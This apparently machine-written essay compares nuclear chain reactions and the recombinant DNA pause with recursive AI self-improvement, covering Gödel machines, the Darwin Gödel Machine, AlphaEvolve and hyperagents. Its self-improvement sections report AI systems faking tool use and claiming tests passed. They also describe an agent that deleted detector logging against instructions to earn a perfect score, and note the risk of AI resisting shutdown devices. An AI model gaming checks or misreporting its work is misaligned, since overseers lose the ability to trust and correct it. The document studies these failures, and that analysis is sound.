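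General Electric's *Additional Analysis of the SL-1 Excursion* (1962) estimates that the reactor went about 2.4 per cent above critical, but its delayed neutrons could keep the rise in power slow only up to 0.7 per cent. Power then doubled every 2.5 milliseconds. At that rate, it takes about 85 milliseconds to go from one watt to nearly 20,000 megawatts, the peak reported in Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences*. A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds to react to a signal, and Chicago's automatic safety rods took two seconds, so both would have been too slow.

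SL-1 did have a natural brake. Water slowed its neutrons, as graphite did in Chicago, so boiling the water away would lower k. Similar test reactors had survived power surges this way. But SL-1's fuel plates were twice as thick as theirs, so the heat took longer to reach the water. General Electric calculated that once steam began to form, at least six milliseconds would have to pass before there was enough to stop the surge. Before then, the hottest fuel vaporized and burst, which drove out the water and ended the reaction. Water slammed into the lid of the reactor vessel, the vessel jumped nine feet, and all three men died.

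Nobody knows why the rod came out so far. The rods had been sticking in the preceding weeks, so one of the men may have pulled too hard. The crews knew that removing the central rod would make the reactor critical. When investigators asked other operators whether they had known this, they answered "Of course!" and said they had often talked about yanking the rod out if the Russians came. SL-1 could start with every rod fully in except one, whereas any one strip left in the Chicago pile kept it off.

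### Yudkowsky's analogy with self-improving AI

Fermi's group could control the pile because they had an equation for the reaction, had measured in advance where it would become self-sustaining, relied on a natural delay, and had a brake that worked without anyone deciding to use it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, has for years used the pile to think about self-improving AI. His original point was that a perfectly regular cycle can still produce a sudden change. The uranium bricks are the same at a k of 0.9994 as at a k of 1.0006, but the reaction dies out at the first value and keeps growing at the second. Adding layer 57 to the pile therefore had a very different effect from adding layer 56.

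Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applied this to AI in three scenarios. If k is below 1, each improvement yields less than the last and progress dies out. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually, and people have some chance to react. In the third scenario, an AI is "prompt critical", meaning it can use its gains at once, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing computing power, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. Yudkowsky added in a footnote that he meant the pile only as a simple process to start from, not as evidence about AI.

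More recently, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has argued that Fermi avoided disaster because he understood the pile, since the experiment had few of the inspectors, committees and rule books that people now associate with safety. It adds that nobody understands AI nearly as well, and grants that Fermi could have been wrong, as the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb were. They assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react, and the explosion was three times as large as they had predicted.

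The contrast between understanding and precaution seems exaggerated. Fermi's group had little paperwork, but it had three automatic shutdown circuits and a man with an axe. By 1961 physicists understood chain reactions far better than in 1942, but the SL-1 reactor accident killed three people who probably knew what the rod could do. Controlling a chain reaction required both Fermi's knowledge and a machine that people could not easily start by mistake.

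AI research has no comparable equation, no agreed k and no known critical value. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) proposes a reproduction number, but current tests cannot measure it. The rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, 9 per cent against a threshold of 15 per cent, is perhaps the closest equivalent to a reading from Fermi's indium foil. Fermi's group could check their curve by adding another layer of bricks, but the 15 per cent threshold comes from an economic model that nobody has tested near that level.

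Yudkowsky gave one reason why a good equation may be hard to find. Every fission is like the last, so physicists can measure one and predict the next billion, but a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and each new discovery may be easier or harder than the one before. Tyrrell, a reader of the 2008 post, objected that Fermi was confident because he had a model, whereas in the debate of the time it was Yudkowsky's opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, who had a model and used it to argue that a sudden takeoff was unlikely. Other readers replied that Hanson was only drawing a rough line through a few historical events, while Fermi knew the mechanism and could test it. That reply is fair, but Yudkowsky had no mechanism he could test either.

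The physicists set the pile's k with their rods, and at such low power the number of neutrons had almost no effect on it. In AI research, by contrast, capability helps determine its own growth rate. People can't set k once and then watch capability rise, because k may change with every new system.

AI development has delays, such as the time it takes to train a model or build a chip factory. Pesce (2026) argues in *Delayed Neutrons* that these delays keep self-improving AI slow enough for human institutions to govern, but that they are getting shorter. Nobody can speed up the decay of a fission fragment, but AI companies compete to shorten their delays and use their own AI systems to help.

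Uranium bricks don't push a cadmium rod back out, or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons. Yudkowsky's own main reservation is that a capable AI system with a goal might do something similar if the brake stood in its way. A shutdown device that worked on one system might then fail on its successor, even if nobody had changed the device.

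## How biologists paused and then regulated recombinant DNA

The biologists who learned to splice genes in the early 1970s worked with bacteria, which copy themselves and could leave the laboratory in somebody's gut. Fermi's group could stop their chain reaction with a strip of metal because it stayed inside the pile. A bacterium that divides once an hour has about 17 million descendants after a day if nothing stops it. In 1974 a group of these biologists asked their whole field to put off the most worrying experiments, and their colleagues agreed. People who want to pause AI research often cite this case, and in 2017 AI researchers drew up principles at Asilomar, the California conference centre where the biologists had met.

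### Why spliced bacteria worried their makers

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources and that a living cell can copy. Talbot describes the usual method in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Bacteria often carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their chromosome. Biologists take out a plasmid, cut it open with an enzyme and mix it with similarly cut DNA from another organism, such as a frog. Some loops close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The biologists put these loops back into bacteria, and whenever a bacterium divides, both daughter cells get a copy. The added DNA makes up less than a thousandth of the new bacterium's total DNA.

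Most biologists used the bacterium *E. coli*. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) pointed out that strains of *E. coli* commonly live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. New DNA could therefore both multiply as its host divided and cross into unintended hosts.

Most recombinant bacteria would probably have died out in competition with natural strains. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) reasoned that foreign genes usually slow a bacterium's growth. If a spliced strain makes up 90 per cent of a population but grows 10 per cent more slowly than its natural competitor, it falls to one in a million after 207 generations, or between eight and nine days at an hour per generation. If the total population is constant,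 this strain has an R slightly below 1. But a gene for resistance to an antibiotic could push R above 1 in anyone taking the drug, and natural gene swapping had already spread such resistance widely over the previous 20 years.

### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar conference

Participants at a 1973 scientific meeting voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and the academy formed a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. Berg had given up a plan to put tumour virus genes into bacteria two years earlier. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to learn that some of the scientists requesting plasmids were planning the same kind of experiment.

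In July 1974 the committee's eleven members published a letter asking scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

1. making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to produce toxins;
2. joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid.

They also urged caution in splicing animal DNA into bacteria. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to have the hazards tested and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern was based on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had made some of the first recombinant plasmids, so they were asking for restraint in their own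 field. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

About 150 people attended the meeting at Asilomar in February 1975, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Participants decided that most of the work should go ahead, with containment as strict as the estimated risk required. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. The lowest required laboratory coats and banned eating and smoking, and the next also banned sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. Precautions were to be strictest at the start and change as people learned more. Participants still wanted to defer a few experiments, including any with DNA from highly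 dangerous pathogens.

Laboratories already had sealed cabinets and air filters for handling dangerous microbes. The new idea at Asilomar was biological containment, which means weakening the bacteria and plasmids so they can't survive or spread outside the laboratory. Like the weighted rods in Chicago, this safeguard works even if nobody notices the accident. But a weakened strain might be hardier than its makers think, so the participants wanted researchers to test it rigorously before relying on it.

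### The 1976 guidelines

NIH's advisory committee first met right after Asilomar. It wrote several drafts of the guidelines, and most of the critics who wrote in about one draft thought it too lax. In December 1975 the members compared three versions and voted on them item by item. They had little data, and in the words of the published guidelines, the hazards "may be guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon". NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, released the final guidelines on 23 June 1976.

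*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that these rules gave every permitted experiment with *E. coli* two grades. The first grade, for physical containment, ran from P1 to P4. P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory with open benches. P2 added safety cabinets for work that might throw droplets into the air, and P3 kept the whole room at low pressure so that air flowed inwards. In a P4 laboratory, people worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets and showered before they left.

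The second grade was for biological containment. EK1 meant the laboratory strain K-12, which rarely settles in a healthy gut but can pass through it alive and might transfer its plasmid to other bacteria on the way. EK2 meant a further weakened version, such as one that needs nutrients scarce in nature or dies in bile. EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

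| Source of the spliced DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Monkeys, apes and people | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Birds and other mammals | P3 with EK2 |
| Fish, frogs and reptiles | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

These grades applied to "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers splice in random fragments from all of an organism's DNA without knowing what each fragment does. The grade could drop one step if researchers used a single gene that was at least 99 per cent pure and free of anything harmful. Primate DNA had the strictest grade because it might contain viruses or genes that work in people. The combinations in the last row had the mildest grade because they had presumably already occurred in nature.

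*Appendix I. Biological Containment*, from a later edition of the guidelines, gives the limit for EK2 as fewer than one in 100 million bacteria escaping, either by surviving or by passing on their DNA. At that limit, an accident that spilled a thousand bacteria would have at most about a one in 100,000 chance of leaving a survivor. But a dense ten-litre culture can hold about ten trillion bacteria, of which up to 100,000 might survive. This helps explain why the rules also capped the volume at ten litres for DNA known to make harmful products, although NIH could grant exceptions.

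The guidelines banned researchers with NIH funding from splicing in genes for potent toxins such as botulinum or snake venom, using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, or deliberately releasing a recombinant organism. NIH could cut off the funding of anyone who broke its rules. British guidelines from the same year were broadly similar but did not ban any specific experiments.

By January 1977 NIH had approved only a few EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system. A shotgun experiment on adult primate tissue therefore required one of the few P4 laboratories. The rules gave biologists a reason to work on safety, since a better-tested strain would let them do the same experiment in a cheaper laboratory.

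### How the rules loosened

In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that E. coli K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. It also let anyone propose further changes, and then revised the rules about every three months.

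About 80 per cent of studies used the K-12 strain of E. coli, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). From January 1980, many of the scientists running these studies only had to notify a committee at their own institution. NIH lowered the physical containment requirements again that November, and in July 1981 its advisory committee voted for a further exemption for K-12.

By 1983, Talbot wrote, researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. Talbot worked at NIH, which had an interest in that conclusion, but an epidemic from a spliced bacterium would have been hard to hide. Less reassuringly, NIH first proposed a formal programme for assessing the risks in April 1979, four months after it had relaxed the rules and nearly five years after Berg's committee had asked for experiments on the hazards. NIH relied heavily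 on expert judgement in the early loosening, and that judgement turned out to be right.

### Why scientists observed the pause

Most biologists gave up little during the pause. It lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment, and given how long a typical project took, few groups probably lost more than one or two projects. Few laboratories could use the technique, which dated only from 1972. Newcomers often had to ask its pioneers for plasmids, which is how Berg learned what some of them were planning. Nobody lost sales either, because the technique had no practical application in early 1975. The letter also included a request for NIH to write the rules, so American biologists who ignored the pause would have defied colleagues who might soon advise their main funder.

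It also mattered that nothing dangerous had escaped. The scientists only had to pause their own research, whose pace depended on grants and conferences rather than on how fast bacteria multiply. They took almost two years to get from the letter to the guidelines, long enough for bacteria that divide every hour to go through about 17,000 generations.

Commercial interest soon grew, and the system was weaker for private companies. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, several of which would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached the floor of either chamber. Two environmental groups, NRDC and EDF, petitioned for regulations that would bind companies as well as universities. NIH instead set up a voluntary compliance scheme in 1980, and 51 companies had registered their safety committees with it by 1983. Some also sought NIH's approval before growing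 large volumes of bacteria that make human insulin. Since the rules were getting milder every few months, this cooperation is weak evidence that companies would have observed a costly halt.

### Who took part, and what they left out

Critics have long complained that the scientists regulated themselves. The 14 original members of NIH's advisory committee were all scientists. One of them, David Hogness, had signed the 1974 letter, did recombinant DNA research and chaired the group that wrote the first draft of the rules. Defenders could reply that hardly anyone else understood the technique, that reporters attended the meetings, and that Fredrickson held a public hearing before he decided. The committee asked for lay members and got two in 1976, a professor of government and a bioethicist. In 1978, after scientists had already settled the basic approach, NIH enlarged the committee to 25 members,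 at least six of them from fields such as law, ethics and public health. It also gave the local community two seats on each institution's committee.

A review in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was a partial test of whether outsiders would have chosen differently from the scientists. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the matter. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH rules with a few extra restrictions. Ordinary people could learn enough to judge, and their answer was close to the scientists'. But scientists had framed the proposal around laboratory safety, and a board that started from a different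 question might have reached a different conclusion.

The Asilomar statement covers accidents, but not weapons or whether people should alter human genes. The National Institutes of Health addressed both subjects briefly in 1976. It called for broad public discussion of altering human genes, and it quoted a government lawyer's opinion that the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited using recombinant DNA to make biological weapons. Asilomar's narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, and a treaty was a better place to address weapons than a laboratory manual. But weakened bacteria protect people only when researchers want to prevent an escape, because someone building a weapon would choose a hardy strain.

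### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now debating whether to stop before making another kind of organism, the mirror bacterium. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things mostly use only one of them. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, but nobody has made one. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade immune defences and cause disease in people, animals and plants, as the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts. If so, a mirror bacterium could have an R above 1 outside the laboratory even though nobody had given it a harmful gene.

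Some scientists doubt parts of the warning. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one scientist's complaint that it neglected how the immune system might respond and how many drugs might work. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist who makes mirror molecules, said that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium on early-stage research.

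Participants at a 2025 conference on the legacy of Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Funders have been slower. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the UK's public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse, and quotes a biosecurity expert disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposed, as a first step, an international code of conduct with voluntary commitments from scientists and funders. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported in late June that scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

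On 20 July 2026 the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for the research it defines as most dangerous. NIH also used its control over funding in 1976. According to ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness office, the policy grew out of a presidential order on the safety of biological research in general, not the campaign over mirror life.

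As in the 1974 case, scientists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone had made one. But biologists in the 1970s could start with K-12, a strain they had studied for years, and relax the rules as they gained experience. No familiar, harmless mirror bacterium exists to start from, and making one to test it would mean taking the risk that scientists warned about.

Useful research also involves some of the same steps as building a mirror bacterium. Mirror versions of proteins seem to last longer in the body, so they might make good drugs, according to BBC Science Focus. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes. People who agree that nobody should build the whole bacterium can still disagree about which part should be the last,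 and biologists have no equivalent of Fermi's curve to show them where to stop. In *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) call for a public conversation about the technologies that lead up to mirror life that is wider than an argument over a ban.

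## Programs that rewrite their own code

Computer scientists have tried two ways to decide whether a program may change its own code. One requires a mathematical proof that the change helps, and the other requires good results on a set of tests. A proof would provide a guarantee that carries over to later versions, but nobody has built a practical system that relies on proofs. Programs have improved themselves through dozens of rounds of testing, though a good test score guarantees much less.

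### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. One part of the program works on its task while another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever people know about its environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for how well the machine is doing. The searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove that making one now gives a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When the searcher finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the searcher too.

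If the machine leaves its code alone, it continues searching and might find a better rewrite later. The test for a rewrite takes this possibility into account, so a rewrite that passes is the best one available, provided the axioms are consistent. The machine can also change its utility function, but only if the new one is better by the standard of the old one.

Some of these proofs would be easy. For example, doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines will almost certainly save more time than making the change takes. But most useful changes to an AI system have no such proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program that writes code. A tool designed for one setup may hinder the program in another, even though adding it seems certain to help. Proving that the tool will help would require axioms that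 predict how a language model will react to it, and nobody has them.

Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even with unlimited time, a machine that needs proofs would miss some improvements. Schmidhuber wasn't worried, because if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". That underrates people, who often try out and adopt changes they can't prove are improvements. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible Gödel machine was out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the systems built on those agents test their changes instead of proving them.

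### The Löbian obstacle

Relying on proof also creates a problem when a machine has to trust its successor, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied in 2013. Yudkowsky's announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a machine runs a dam and may open a gate only after proving that this will flood nobody. It could hand over to a faster successor that has the same axioms and follows the same rule. The machine cannot work out all the successor's decisions in advance, because if it could, it would hardly need the successor. It has to reason in general terms:

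1. The successor will open a gate only after proving that this will flood nobody.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So the successor will flood nobody.

Step 2 fails. Since both machines use the same axioms, the first would have to prove that everything provable from its own axioms is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is impossible for any consistent system T that covers arithmetic:

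if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P

So T can prove that "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. If the machine could establish step 2 for every statement, it could prove every statement, including that 0 = 1 and that opening all the gates will flood nobody. A machine with consistent axioms therefore cannot approve a successor on these grounds, even one that applies the same standard of proof.

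*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that a machine can still approve a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose the first machine has the axioms of arithmetic and three more, each stating that whatever the earlier axioms prove is true. It can approve a successor that lacks the last of these. That successor can approve one that lacks the last two, and the third machine can approve one with arithmetic alone. The fourth machine cannot approve another that uses all of arithmetic. Each machine can prove less than the one before, though it may be faster.

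Other partial solutions restrict the successor or change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting the successor find proofs but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle, and shows that several standard ones become inconsistent when an agent reasons about itself.

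A machine could also give up certainty and reason with probabilities, where Löb's theorem does not hold, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to sketch proofs that certain agents would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. In the simplest proof, the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later version to work anything out. A second proof lets the agent decide case by case, but assumes that its separate decisions never work against each other. Demski and his co-authors call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and are still looking for a better one.

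Current AI systems don't work by proof from fixed axioms, so the obstacle doesn't stop them from changing themselves. But it does show how hard it is to get a guarantee that carries over from each system to a more capable one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, replaces proof with testing. It improves a coding agent, which here is a Python program that calls a language model and gives it tools for running commands and editing files. The model, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet in these experiments, stays the same throughout. The agent rewrites the code around the model, which sets its tools, its instructions and the order in which it works. The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with a single simple one, and repeats these steps:

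1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring are the likeliest choices, but every agent has some chance.
2. A language model reads the parent's test logs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and 50 more if it does well enough. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agents go on to attempt 200.
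5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the tasks used during the run, but from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Nearly a third of the Polyglot gain therefore disappeared on the wider test, probably because selection favours agents that happen to suit the chosen tasks.

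The improvements were sensible and fairly ordinary. Agents learned to view part of a file, to replace a piece of text without overwriting the rest, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. Two agents tried to make finer edits possible. One added options to the existing edit command and solved 23.3 per cent of its tasks, while the other replaced the command with a new one and solved 40.5 per cent. It is hard to see how anyone could have proved in advance which agent would do better.

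Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found that improved agents were better at making further improvements. When the original agent wrote all the modifications, progress soon tapered off. The archive helped too. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their own parents, and a version that always built on the latest agent, instead of drawing on the archive, did worse.

These agents are replicators in Blackmore's sense, but people wrote the rule of selection. In one experiment an agent found a way around it.

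In that experiment, the researchers tried to stop Claude from inventing tool use. When its input was very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a use of a tool that had never happened, including the results, and might report that all tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers made the agent's code log special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was only imitating tool use. Agents could score up to 2 points for avoiding this. One reached 1.67 by legitimate means, such as removing the imaginary results from its output. Another scored a perfect 2 after two modifications without fixing the fault. It had deleted the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the imaginary tool use was no longer detected.

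The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and this kind of gaming happened more often when they left it visible. Hiding a test therefore reduces gaming but does not prevent it. Requiring proof of improvement would not have prevented it either. A Gödel machine with the same score as its utility function could have proved that deleting the markers would raise the score, and would then have deleted them.

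### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a similar loop to improve other programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person first supplies instructions, some starting code and an evaluator, a program that scores the results. Language models then propose changes to the code. The evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best ones go into a database that the models draw on for their next proposals. The database also preserves some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

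Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way of scheduling jobs, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini, Google's main family of models, by an average of 23 per cent. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it did this by measuring how long each version took, without any information about the hardware. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports that the faster routine cut training time by 1 per cent, and that AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, another routine that language models use, by up to 32.5 per cent.

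AlphaEvolve runs on models such as Gemini, so it has helped to train its own successors. This feedback is still weak. If each new Gemini model led to another 1 per cent saving, it would take about 69 models to halve the training time. The gain from any one routine is also limited. If making a routine 23 per cent faster saves only 1 per cent of training time, the routine took up about 5 per cent of that time, and eliminating it entirely would save no more than that. To keep reducing training time, AlphaEvolve has to find other parts of the process to speed up.

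In May 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve was helping to design the next generation of TPUs, the chips on which Google trains its models. AlphaEvolve had also reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20 per cent, and had led to compiler improvements that shrank the storage needed for software by nearly 9 per cent. Digital Today's *Google DeepMind releases one year results for AlphaEvolve* adds that the system took two days to improve the rules for what a computer keeps in its fast memory, a job that can take people months. That greatly shortens one step of chip design, though the chips still have to be manufactured.

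Using AlphaEvolve still takes human work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a run that tried about 2,500 designs for probes, small programs that read a model's internal signals. The researchers built the test environment, did a small run, and checked the results on data that AlphaEvolve had not used. Before starting a larger run, they had to find out why those results lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimizing.

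### Hyperagents and other successors

The DGM's agents could not edit the human-written procedure for turning test logs into ideas for new features. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both an agent for the task and an agent that modifies the program, and it can rewrite both. This matters most outside coding, because an agent that gets better at writing poetry, for instance, doesn't thereby get better at editing its own code.

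On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, about as much as the DGM did. The results on two other tasks, each scored on a different scale, were as follows.

| Task | Starting agent | Original DGM | DGM that people adapted to the task | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0 | 0 | 0.590 | 0.710 |
| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0 | 0.348 | 0.372 |

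The first row exaggerates the progress, because the starting agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The differences between the last two columns are small enough to be due to chance. Still, hyperagents at least matched a system that people had adapted by hand for each task.

The researchers then took hyperagents that had evolved on these two tasks and had them produce new agents for a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the original hyperagent typically achieved no improvement, and neither did agents from the adapted DGM. The evolved hyperagents achieved substantial improvement. They had acquired general methods for improving agents, such as keeping a memory between rounds and tracking which changes had worked. This comes closer to Good's argument than the DGM did, because the hyperagents became better at making improvements.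 But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown improvement that accelerates by itself.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two more successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Live-SWE-Agent's approach shortens the generation time and leaves less opportunity to inspect a change before the agent uses it.

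Faults can also pass from one version to the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with hyperagents. Programs normally check a website's security certificate to confirm that they have reached the right site. The experimenters added tasks with certificates that would fail, and the hyperagent wrote itself a permanent instruction to skip the check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Copies of the Morris worm, by contrast, did not inherit immortality. Selection will not remove a fault that doesn't lower the test score, so somebody has to look for it.

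### What limits the loops and what people decide

The DGM and hyperagents both use a fixed language model, because training a new one in every round would cost too much. A better model can make the evolved code more useful. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the DGM's best agent solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that newer models need less elaborate code around them for such tasks, so some of what the DGM discovered may become unnecessary. AI companies can go further, since their AI systems also help to train new models.

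All these loops also need a score that a computer can calculate quickly and that reflects what people want. Such a score is easy to find for the speed of a routine and much harder to find for the quality of a scientific paper. The hyperagents that judged papers were scored on how well they matched past conference decisions, so they learned to predict the judgments of reviewers, who may have been wrong. Pu and colleagues cite a case in which the score used to accept changes rose while independently measured correctness fell.

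Gains should level off as a loop reaches the limit of what its model can do or its benchmark can measure, but nobody knows how soon. The DGM was still improving during its 80 rounds, and its designers left open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

| System | What it can change | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All of its own code | The axioms and the first utility function |
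| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around its language model | The model, the benchmark, how to propose features and how to choose parents |
| AlphaEvolve | The program that people give it | The problem, the starting code, the evaluator and whether to use the result |
| Hyperagents | The code around the model, including the part that makes changes | The model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, how to choose parents |

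Nobody approves the individual changes that the Darwin Gödel Machine makes to its own code. The researchers ran the agents in a sealed-off environment with time limits, monitored the changes, and kept the archive so that they could trace or undo any of them. These safeguards were enough for a few hundred small programs.

Much of people's control comes from the parts that the agents cannot edit, but the researchers mostly fixed those parts for reasons other than control. The DGM's designers fixed its method of choosing parents because evolving it might have taken exponentially more computing power. The hyperagents team fixed that method to isolate the effect of self-modification, and has already reported preliminary results from letting agents change it too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest a deliberate safeguard, a part that the system can never modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.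 That part would also have to protect its sources of information, because the agent that deleted the markers the detector relied on never touched the detector itself.

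## AI systems doing AI research at Anthropic

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept the same language model. At Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, Claude now does much of the work of building the next Claude. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company in 2026 to find out whether this had sped up progress. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace had roughly doubled. It is harder to say whether the acceleration could continue without more people or chips, because a feedback loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to sustain itself.

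### What Claude does and what people still do

Building a leading AI model takes both engineering, such as writing code and supervising training, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company divided this work in the first half of 2026.

| Step | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Wrote more than 80 per cent of it | Set the goals, directed and reviewed |
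| Checking code | Read proposed changes for bugs and security flaws | Reviewed code too, which became a bottleneck |
| Fixing faults | Found, in about two hours, why an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs | Pointed Claude at the problem |
| Running experiments | Rewrote, ran and timed code to reach a set goal | Chose the goal and the measure of success |
| Designing experiments | Proposed and tested hypotheses on a given problem | Chose the problem and the scoring |
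| Setting direction | Little | Decided which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to give up |

People who delegate this much can lose track of the work. One employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude's share was more than 80 per cent in May 2026, and in a securities filing that October Anthropic put the share for September at over 90 per cent. The May figure is probably too low, because the count misses some of Claude's lines, and some of the remainder comes from software that generates code automatically.

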